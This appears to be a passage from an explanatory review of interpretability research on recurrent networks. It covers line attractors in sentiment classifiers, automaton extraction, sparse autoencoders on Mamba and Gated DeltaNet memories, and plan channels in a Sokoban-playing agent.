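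A network of 100 units that had to output the average of its last two input pulses needed a different kind of memory, because the pulses could take any value. Its slow points formed an approximate plane, with one dimension for each stored value, although nobody had designed this arrangement.

### A line that adds up sentiment

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that read real text. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and two other kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. These networks learned from labels, unlike the language model that contained the sentiment neuron.

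In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the top two or three principal components accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the hidden state. With no input, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps. A search found about 500 near-fixed points along a nearly straight line. This line ran in the direction to which the output layer responds, with positive sentiment at one end and negative at the other. Such a line of near-fixed points is called a *line attractor*, and it can store a continuous quantity because the state can stop anywhere along it.

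To see how words move the state, Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated the effect of a word $x$ after a further $k$ steps as

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,\big(\ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}} x\big)$$

The matrix $J^{\text{inp}}$ determines how the word immediately changes the state. For each pattern $a$, $\ell_a$ measures how much of that change excites the pattern, and $r_a$ is the direction in which the state then moves. For the slowest pattern, $r_1$ pointed along the line. Words like "amazing" and words like "horrible" moved the state in opposite directions along it, and neutral words had little effect.

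The slowest pattern had a memory time of about 1,000 words, and the next two had memory times of about 100 words. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end of the review the slowest pattern would retain roughly 84 per cent of the first word's effect, and a pattern with a memory time of 100 words would retain 17 per cent.

If this were all the network did, it would add up a score for each word and ignore word order. A bag-of-words model does the same, so it is a useful comparison. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. SST is the collection of short film reviews used in the sentiment neuron tests. The plain network has no gates.

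| Reviews | Bag of words | Plain network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.37 | 92.96 | 95.84 | 95.05 |
| IMDB | 88.53 | 87.08 | 86.86 | 86.93 |
| SST | 79.74 | 78.09 | 80.25 | 80.09 |

Adding up words achieves most of the accuracy on every collection, and on IMDB it is more accurate than any of the networks. The task requires little more than that, which may be why the networks are so easy to summarise.

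The linear approximation works less well as a replacement for the network. It uses the nearest fixed point at each step and predicts the next state with an error of about 10 per cent. These errors build up over a review, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues report that classification with the linearised LSTM was "much worse". A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM. The line attractor therefore explains the LSTM's main strategy, but not every step of its computation.

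### How "not" changes the next word

The gated networks beat the bag-of-words model on Yelp by about two percentage points, and a line attractor alone could not explain why. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that shuffling the words of each review removed most of this advantage. The networks must have been using word order, as in phrases like "not bad".

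A GRU was first trained on an invented language in which "good" scored +1, "extremely" doubled the score of the next word and "not" reversed the sign of the next four words' scores. Sentiment words moved the network's state along a line, but "extremely" and "not" pushed it off the line. The same word had a different effect there, so "good" changed the output by +2 after "extremely" and by −1 after "not". The state returned to the line one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not".

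To find which words behave like this in a GRU trained on Yelp, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed $J^{\text{inp}}$, the network's response to the following word. Words such as "not", "never" and "definitely" caused large changes. Two directions contained 96.2 per cent of the variation in the sideways pushes, with average memory times of 2.6 and 4.3 words.

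Removing the sideways movement at every step left the network unable to handle these phrases and significantly reduced its accuracy, while removing random directions had a negligible effect. The network's initial state was also off the line, in a region that strengthened the effect of the first few words of a review.

These findings led to a better bag-of-words model, in which modifier words change the scores of later words by an amount that fades with distance, and the beginning and end of a review get extra weight. On Yelp, the changes raised accuracy from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent, closing about 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU's 95.84. On IMDB, they raised it from 89.47 to 90.75 per cent, closing about 60 per cent of the gap to the best network, an LSTM at 91.59. The account of the Yelp network is therefore largely complete, but more remains unexplained on IMDB.

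### Turning a network into a finite automaton

Another way to summarise a network that accepts or rejects strings of symbols is to divide its state space into regions and ignore the exact position within each one. The result is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the symbol read. For example, an automaton that rejects strings containing three zeros in a row needs four states: no zeros just read, one zero, two zeros, and failed. Reading a 1 returns it to the first state unless it has already failed.

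Earlier methods divided each unit's range into intervals. Even with only two intervals per unit, a state of 50 units has $2^{50}$ regions. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoids this by using an existing learning algorithm called L*. The algorithm tests whether the trained network accepts various strings, then builds a candidate automaton, the smallest one consistent with the results.

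The method then compares this proposal with a second automaton, built by dividing the network's state space into regions. At first the whole space is one region. When the two automata disagree about a string, the method checks how the network classifies it. If the proposal is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample and revises the proposal. If the division is too coarse, the method splits one region in two and compares the automata again.

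On seven standard test languages, the method recovered the correct automaton from each GRU in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained nine GRUs, with 50 to 500 units per layer, on random languages that needed ten states. Eight of the automata had 10 or 11 states and one had 155. The extracted automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8 per cent of random strings on average, even for strings of 1,000 symbols.

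The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. An LSTM trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses scored 100 per cent on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the method found that the network accepted `5x.nem`, which has no @ sign. No small automaton matched this network. After about three minutes the method proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

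An automaton also cannot count without limit. For a GRU trained on balanced parentheses, each new counterexample let the automaton handle one more level of nesting, up to eight. The counting units that Suzgun and colleagues found give a shorter description of such a network, because one rule covers every depth. The automaton describes the network's decisions but does not show how many units hold the count.

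### When the division into groups matters

A summary of the whole state may hide a division of labour between units. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained individual networks, each on 20 tasks at once. After training, the units formed clusters that took part in different sets of tasks. They found that these clusters emerge only under certain conditions, so learning many tasks does not guarantee them.

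Clusters based on activity still need a causal test. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* tested them in a network of 256 units that communicate by brief pulses. It cut the outputs of one cluster at a time, then left only one cluster active. A cluster could matter much more for a task when the stimulus arrived through one input than through another. Labelling each cluster with a single task would have hidden this difference.

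Networks can also separate tasks by direction. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* trained 20 networks on five choice tasks. The networks used largely overlapping sets of directions for four of the tasks, and directions nearly at right angles to these for the fifth, which presented the options one after another. Every unit could in principle contribute to both sets of directions.

Networks with very simple connections help to show when separate groups are necessary. Suppose the recurrent weight matrix is the product of two vectors, $W = m n^\top$. All the feedback then passes through one number, $\kappa$, and the state is

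$$h(t) = \kappa(t)\, m + \sum_l v_l(t)\, I_l$$

where $v_l$ is a smoothed version of input $l$ and $I_l$ contains its weights to the units. With two inputs, the state has at most three dimensions, however many units there are. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* found that a network of this kind could solve the task it studied. By the theory it draws on, more complex weight matrices allow more quantities like $\kappa$, while the number of distinct populations of units limits what the network can compute with them.

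In 2022, Dubreuil and colleagues tested which tasks need more than one population of units. They fitted a statistical description to the weights of a trained network, generated new networks at random from it, and checked whether these could also do the task. A single population was enough for simple decisions and for remembering a value. Tasks needed several populations when a cue changed the correct response to the same input.

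The slope of tanh suggests why the units matter. Suppose one population passes on sounds and another passes on images, and a cue adds 2 to the input of every unit in the sound population. Their slope drops from 1 to 0.07, so sounds have only 7 per cent of their usual effect. The fixed points and eigenvalues would show that the response to sounds had changed, but explaining the change requires knowing which units the cue reaches.

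### Do separately trained networks reach the same dynamics?

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found line attractors in all four kinds of network they trained on sentiment, although one plain network also had an unstable oscillation. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) tested whether networks agree in this way on tasks from neuroscience. In one task, a cue selected which of two noisy signals the network had to add up.

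They trained 40 networks with different random starting weights, drawn at four different scales. Every network learned two lines of near-fixed points, one for each cue. To compare networks without matching their units, Qian and Pehlevan measured how well the activity $X$ of one network predicts the activity $Y$ of another on the same inputs:

$$r^2(X, Y) = 1 - \min_M \frac{\lVert XM - Y \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

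A score of 1 means that every unit in the second network is a weighted sum of units in the first, even if no two units match. The 40 networks all predicted one another very well.

Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks, penalising them when their activity could be used to predict that of the earlier networks. The new networks still solved the task, but used oscillations instead of lines of fixed points. The method also produced networks that stored three signs, as in Sussillo and Barak's experiment, without keeping each combination of signs at a stable fixed point. The task therefore doesn't require the usual solution, although ordinary training tends to produce it.

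On other tasks, ordinary training produces different solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks with identical settings, though these fell into a handful of types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures across training runs on one task. Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, describe a conventionally trained network as a single point in a vast space of possible solutions. How far networks agree seems to depend heavily on the task, so one has to check several networks before treating a mechanism as general.

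### Small activity with a large effect

As in Elman's network, the leading principal components can leave out something important. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that the top two did not show the sideways movements caused by "not" and "extremely". They discovered these movements only by looking for changes in the network's response to the next word.

In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) show that even a linear network can solve a very simple task in different ways, depending on its constraints. The network receives a number and has to output it after a delay. If its weights must stay small, the best solution for all but short delays is close to a line attractor that holds the number throughout. If its total activity must stay small, it does better to store the number faintly and amplify it just before the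 output is due.

Suppose the signal passes through three directions in turn, with size 0.01 in the first, 0.1 in the second and 1 in the third, and the output is read from the third. The first direction accounts for about 0.01 per cent of the total squared activity, so PCA would rank it last, but removing the signal while it is in that direction removes the whole output. Adding 0.01 to the first direction at that moment doubles the output, while adding 0.01 to the third when the output is read changes it by only 1 per cent.

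Qian and Pehlevan found the same mismatch in the networks they optimised for low activity. The more they emphasised low activity, the more dimensions the weights used, while the activity still appeared to have only a few. These networks were also the most sensitive to noise, which limits how far a practical network could go towards low activity. Ordinary training also favours the line attractor in this task.

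### Changing inputs and language models

A fixed point exists only for a constant input. In the sentiment classifiers, an analysis with zero input worked well because most words barely moved the state. Gates can make such an analysis misleading. The LSTM unit in the quotation example had a forget gate of 0.99 inside the quotation and 0.05 at the closing mark. If we ignore the unit's effect on its own gates, its memory time drops from 99.5 steps to 0.3 within one character. No single eigenvalue describes this unit, which is useful because its memory time changes. Sussillo and Barak left continuously varying inputs to future work and warned that their tasks were intentionally simple.

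In *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025) studied the theory of networks with random inputs and simple recurrent weights. They found that activity stayed low-dimensional when the inputs were low-dimensional, but could become high-dimensional when the inputs were. So the state of a network with simple recurrent weights can't always be drawn in two or three dimensions.

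Language models are harder to summarise than classifiers. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a network that sorts text into $N$ classes typically keeps its evidence in a region of $N-1$ dimensions, such as a line for two classes or a triangle for three. A language model has to choose among thousands of possible next words, and the quantities it needs to store vary from one sentence to the next, so nobody can list them in advance.

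Transformers look back at a growing store of vectors for all the earlier words instead of updating one state of fixed size, so the equation $h^* = F(h^*, x)$ does not directly apply to them. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo named networks with attention, the mechanism transformers use to look back, as a direction for future research.

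## How are today's recurrent models read?

The computation a transformer needs grows with the square of the length of the text. Some newer language models return to recurrence because a fixed-size memory keeps the computation per step constant. Their memory works differently from an LSTM's, and researchers mostly study these models with sparse autoencoders, which replace the network's own units with directions learned from data.

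### A memory in the form of a matrix

Mamba is a *state-space model*, a kind of recurrent model whose memory update is linear in the previous memory. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, write the update of one Mamba layer as

$$H_t = F_a(c_t) \odot H_{t-1} + F_b(c_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the layer's memory, and $c_t$ combines the current token (a word or part of a word) with the few tokens before it. $F_a$ acts as a forget gate, and $F_b$ supplies the new content.

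This looks like the LSTM's cell update, except that both terms depend only on recent input. In an LSTM, the hidden state is an input to every gate, so unit 1150 in Lakretz and colleagues' model could help keep the number units' gates shut until the verb. A Mamba layer's memory cannot control its own gates, so such a signal has to come from a lower layer.

In several of these models each token adds a whole matrix to the memory. For the Gated DeltaNet layers of the Qwen3.5 language models, Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, gives the update

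$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t v_t^\top$$

The token produces a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the layer stores their product. The number $\alpha_t$ is a forget gate for the whole matrix, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the write. The term in brackets erases what the memory held under the same key before the new write. A later token reads the memory with a query $q$ by computing $S^\top q$, which returns the values whose keys resemble the query.

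An invented example shows why plotting one entry of this matrix is unhelpful. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be 1, and let the first token store the value (2, 1) under the key (0.6, 0.8). A second token then stores (−1, 3) under (0.8, −0.6), a key at right angles to the first key.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Read with the first key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After token 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | (2, 1) |
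| After token 2 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | −1.0 | (2, 1) |

All four entries change at the second token, and one changes sign, but the first value is still stored in full. A plot of the top-left entry alone would wrongly suggest that the network had lost most of some stored information.

The equation also gives no reason to expect single entries to have individual meanings. Rotating all the keys and queries together, and the memory with them, leaves the layer's output unchanged, because a single forget gate covers the whole matrix. Mamba's $F_a$ scales every entry separately, so there is more reason to expect its entries to mean something individually. Matrix memories also have many entries. One Gated DeltaNet layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest Qwen model Young studied, has 16 matrices of 16,384 numbers each, about 262,000 in all, compared with 512 cell values in the largest single-layer LSTM of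 Karpathy and colleagues.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector of activations $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large set, called its dictionary. In the simplest version that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

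and training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Each $f_i$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the copy of $h$. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Training also has to hold the columns at length 1, because longer columns would allow smaller strengths, and so a smaller penalty, for the same copy.

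The two terms conflict even when only one feature is present. If its true strength is $s$, the loss $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is smallest at $f = s - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and one of strength 0.08 comes out as 0. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less accurate. Some newer versions avoid the shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest strengths, but they then keep the same number of features whether the input is simple or complicated.

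Each feature is a weighted group of units. Its column assigns a weight to every coordinate of $h$, as a probe does, but the method doesn't require anyone to choose a property or label text first. Unlike PCA, the dictionary can also contain many more directions than $h$ has coordinates, which makes the method appealing if networks do store features in superposition.

A feature has just one strength at each token, though, so it adds a row to the table of activations, and researchers can colour a text by it as Karpathy and colleagues coloured *War and Peace* by a cell. In practice, researchers usually name a feature from the passages where it is strongest, which has the same weaknesses as using top K contexts.

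Most studies apply the method to the *residual stream*, the vector that each layer adds its output to and passes to the next. In a recurrent model, this vector contains information about the current token and what the layers have retrieved from memory at that token, rather than the memory itself.

### Matching features between Mamba and a transformer

Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. The two models have no units that obviously correspond. The team trained a separate autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of Mamba's 24 layers and Pythia's 12. They then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose strength correlated most closely with its own.

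The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. To interpret this number, the team repeated the search with a second Pythia with a different random seed, and then with a second set of autoencoders for the original Pythia.

| Pythia features matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| A second Pythia | 0.76 |
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore made little more difference than retraining the same one. Mamba has a slight advantage in the search because its 24 layers provide about 590,000 candidate features, twice as many as the second Pythia. When the team matched ordinary units instead of features, they found almost no similarity between the two models.

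The average also doesn't show which kinds of feature match most closely. Over 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a partner with a correlation above 0.95, but the ones Wang and colleagues inspected at that level mostly responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix, which any competent language model has to distinguish. More complex features tended to have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and features below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

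All of this describes the features without testing whether either model uses them. Wang and colleagues did intervene, but on Mamba's memory. They used random sequences in which a pair of tokens, such as "blue lamp", appears once and "blue" appears again later, so the model should predict "lamp". They then used path patching, which copies activity from another run but limits its effect to chosen routes, to replace one layer's memory with its value from a run where a different word followed "blue".

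At layer 17 this lowered the model's score for "lamp", before conversion into a probability, by between 8 and 10. Layer 20 had a smaller effect and no other layer had a consistent one. The team then replaced the input to layer 17's memory at individual tokens. Replacing it at "lamp" did almost nothing, while replacing it at the next token lowered the score by at least 9. The layer stores the pair one step late, so a plot of this memory along the text would show the information under the wrong word. The convolution that produces $c_t$ combines the two words, but it could already do so at "lamp", and Wang and colleagues could not explain the delay.

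Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, made a similar comparison in September 2026, between Mamba-130m and the smaller Pythia-70m. They used 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and one layer from the middle of each model, and recorded only whether each feature was on or off. For two features $m$ and $p$, they divided the number of tokens where both were on by the number where at least one was:

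$$J(m, p) = \frac{|m \cap p|}{|m \cup p|}$$

They report that 99.98 per cent of Mamba's 12,288 features were "aligned" with a Pythia feature. But they counted a pair as aligned if $J$ exceeded 0.35, a cut-off they took from the data, and the highest $J$ for any pair was 0.41. If two features are on equally often and $J$ is 0.35, each is on for only about half of the tokens where the other is on. Even at 0.41, the share is 58 per cent.

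Whether 0.35 is high depends on how often the features are on. Two unrelated features, each on for a share $p$ of tokens, have an expected $J$ of about $p/(2-p)$. If $p$ is 1 per cent, this is 0.005, and 0.35 would be far above chance. If $p$ is 52 per cent, chance alone would give 0.35. Nagaraj and colleagues do not report these rates and acknowledge that they have no chance baseline. Their result gives little support to the claim that the two models represent text almost identically. The study by Wang and colleagues, which has two comparison runs, is much better evidence.

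Nagaraj and colleagues also looked at the three features that fell below the cut-off. One responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capitals in Spanish text, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after a time in a table. They hypothesise that Mamba's limited memory forces it to represent unrelated formatting with one feature, but they did no intervention that could test this. Mamba's smaller dictionary, with 12,288 features to Pythia's 32,768, could produce such mixtures by itself.

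### Replacing a single write

Young's May 2026 preprint studies the memory itself. An ordinary autoencoder can treat the memory matrix as one long vector, but its features may not have the form of anything the model could write. *WriteSAE* makes each feature, which Young calls an atom, a product of two vectors, the same form as a write. Each atom therefore takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384.

Young trained these autoencoders on the memory of Qwen3.5-0.8B as it processed 5,000 passages of web text. In the matrix he studied most, at layer 9, only 316 of the 2,048 atoms were active on the validation text. Some had recognisable triggers, such as punctuation next to the numerals of a list or pieces of a name the text had just introduced.

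He then tested each atom by replacing the model's own write with it at positions where the atom was active, and letting the model continue. For comparison, he deleted the write or inserted a random atom of the same strength. The table gives the median shift in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes.

| Layer | Learned atom | Write deleted | Random atom | Learned atom better than deletion |
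|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The atom did better than deletion at 92.4 per cent of the 4,851 positions, but that is a weak test. Judging by the medians, the atom avoided about 60 per cent of the damage at layer 9, but less than a third at layers 1 and 17. The atoms capture some of what the model writes but miss a good deal of it.

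The atoms' form was not essential in this model. Young also trained an ordinary autoencoder on the flattened matrix and reduced each feature to the nearest product of two vectors. These features beat deletion 91.36 per cent of the time at layer 9, against 91.25 per cent for the atoms. In Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, the atoms' form did help. They beat deletion 82.85 per cent of the time, against 76.30 per cent for the ordinary autoencoder's features.

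Later steps can only transform what a token has written, so Young estimates a write's effect on a later prediction by multiplying three quantities: the product of the forget gates between the write and the prediction, the match between the atom and the later query, and the match between the atom and the predicted word's output weights. For eight atoms, the formula accounted for a median of 98 per cent of the variation in the measured effects. In a broader test on 2,000 combinations of word and context, it predicted the direction of the effect in 84.6 per cent of cases, but the predicted and measured sizes had a correlation of only 0.16.

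Young also used the formula to steer the text. He picked a word the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th and wrote the direction that should favour it into the memory at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal write size. The word then appeared within 20 tokens in all 300 trials, up from a third. The rate over all 1,200 trials, which included three other kinds of target word, was 25 per cent. That is exactly 300 successes, so the method must have failed every time on the other three kinds. The steering is also weak evidence about the learned atoms, because the direction came from the model's output weights and not from the autoencoder.

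Erasing an atom is a more direct test. Erasing one atom at 150 positions where it was active lowered the probability of the word it most affected by a median of about 11 per cent.

Young reports that steering had no effect in Mamba-2, although the replacement test still favoured the atoms 88.1 per cent of the time. In the larger Qwen3.5-4B, the atoms beat deletion only 48 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the memory more accurately than in the small model. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the features resemble what the model writes to memory.

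### Are the features the right units?

A list of features would be most useful if it were the only correct one. Leask and colleagues call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of parts that do not divide further. They looked for such a set in two transformers, mainly GPT-2, by comparing autoencoders whose dictionaries differed in size.

To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction contained information the smaller dictionary lacked. When they doubled the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure".

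Larger dictionaries also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine features, such as "blue square", need only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. These parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the dictionary's features are not just sums of simpler ones.

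The autoencoder's reconstruction is also never complete. The last column below shows how much of the model's performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, on a scale where replacing them with zeros scores 0.

| Features in the dictionary | Active at once | Squared error | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
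| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

With 128 times as many features, the error fell by little more than half. Nobody can find what the remaining error contains by looking through the features.

Training the same autoencoder again also gives a different list. In Young's experiments, fewer than 1 per cent of atoms recurred with nearly the same direction under a new random seed. Wang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders on one model, but they compared when features were active. Young compared directions, which is stricter because two features can respond to the same words yet point in different directions.

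One reply to these objections is that features need not be unique to be useful. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is reasonable for steering a model or searching for a known concept, where one can check the result directly, but it is less helpful for finding out everything a memory contains.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, suggest that the relations between features may be stable even if the features are not. They paired features from different transformers by when they were active, then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models, allowing for rotation. The arrangements were much more alike than with random pairs. However, they kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their five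 strongest tokens, and discarded those that responded to punctuation or spaces. This filtering raised the scores considerably, so the result applies to the features that match best. Young similarly argues that the proportion of atoms in a recurrent memory that closely resemble single writes stays about the same from one training run to the next, even though the individual atoms change.

### Two accounts of a network that plans

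Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Guez and colleagues showed in 2019 that a recurrent network could learn to play it very well from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. The network solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

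The network has three convolutional LSTM layers. Each layer's state has 32 *channels*, each a map of the board with one unit per square. The weights are the same at every square, so the design itself makes each channel a group of units, which can be shown as a picture of the board. The network updates its layers three times before every move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to look for plans in a recurrent network. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would next step onto it, and from where. Each probe had 160 weights and read only the network's 32 activations at that square, so it could hardly work out a plan by itself. The probes still did far better than the same kind of probe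 applied to the board, and reading the neighbouring squares as well added little.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps at the start, its predictions became more accurate with each internal update. In examples, routes seemed to grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, and to change when they led nowhere. The team calls this part of its evidence qualitative.

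To test whether the network follows these plans, they built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. They then added the probes' directions to the network's state to mark the short route as unused and the long route as the one to take. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. The control used probes with random weights.

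| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes varied widely, and some of their successes may come from disrupting the short route enough that the network didn't take it. The trained probes did clearly better in every layer, so the plan influences the moves.

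Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another network of the same design and could read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand. In 20 of them, a high value on a square meant that a box there would later move in one direction. Another 10 did the same for the player, and 29 combined several directions. The team could not interpret 21 channels. Because they report every channel, readers can see how common the clear ones are, which they could not tell from the pictures of Karpathy and colleagues.

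They checked the labels by repeatedly erasing what the channels had carried over from the previous update, while letting them respond to the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. Changing the box channels made the network take a chosen alternative action in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent when using a probe's direction. For the player's movement, changing the channels worked in 53.2 per cent of cases and using a probe's direction in 20.7 per cent.

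Some channels store moves planned for later. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push well in advance, and the matching short-term channel activates only after the first push.

After identifying the channels that held the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights between them. If a box is in column 2 of a corridor and its target is in column 6, the box has to move right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. Weights that respond to boxes and targets switch on the "right" channel at columns 2 and 5. Other weights, which the team calls *plan extension kernels*, copy activity one square forwards from the box and one square backwards from the target, which fills in columns 3 and 4. A wall in the way produces a negative value, which the same kernels carry back along the route, erasing the route. Weaker kernels connect channels for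 different directions, so the route turns only when it cannot continue straight. If two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

This explains the forward and backward growth that Bush and colleagues had seen but could not trace to the weights. It also led to a new intervention. The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards, and long routes tended to fade on larger ones. When the team multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, the network solved a single 40 by 40 puzzle. The team could not have learned from a probe which weights to change.

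The probes still show things that the channels do not. Bush and colleagues changed the network's plans over whole puzzles, whereas the scores of Taufeeque and colleagues count single moves. Bush's team also followed the network through training and found that it began to benefit from extra time at about the stage when they could read its plans with probes. Because probes do not depend on each channel having a clear meaning, the team could also apply them to a network without recurrence, where they report evidence of planning.

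The two teams studied different networks. Bush and colleagues' network took a symbolic version of an 8 by 8 board as input, while Taufeeque and colleagues' took coloured images. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more networks they trained from different seeds, this time labelling the channels automatically. The readable channels are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, though the design makes them easier to find than in a language model, where there is no board to match the parts of the state to.
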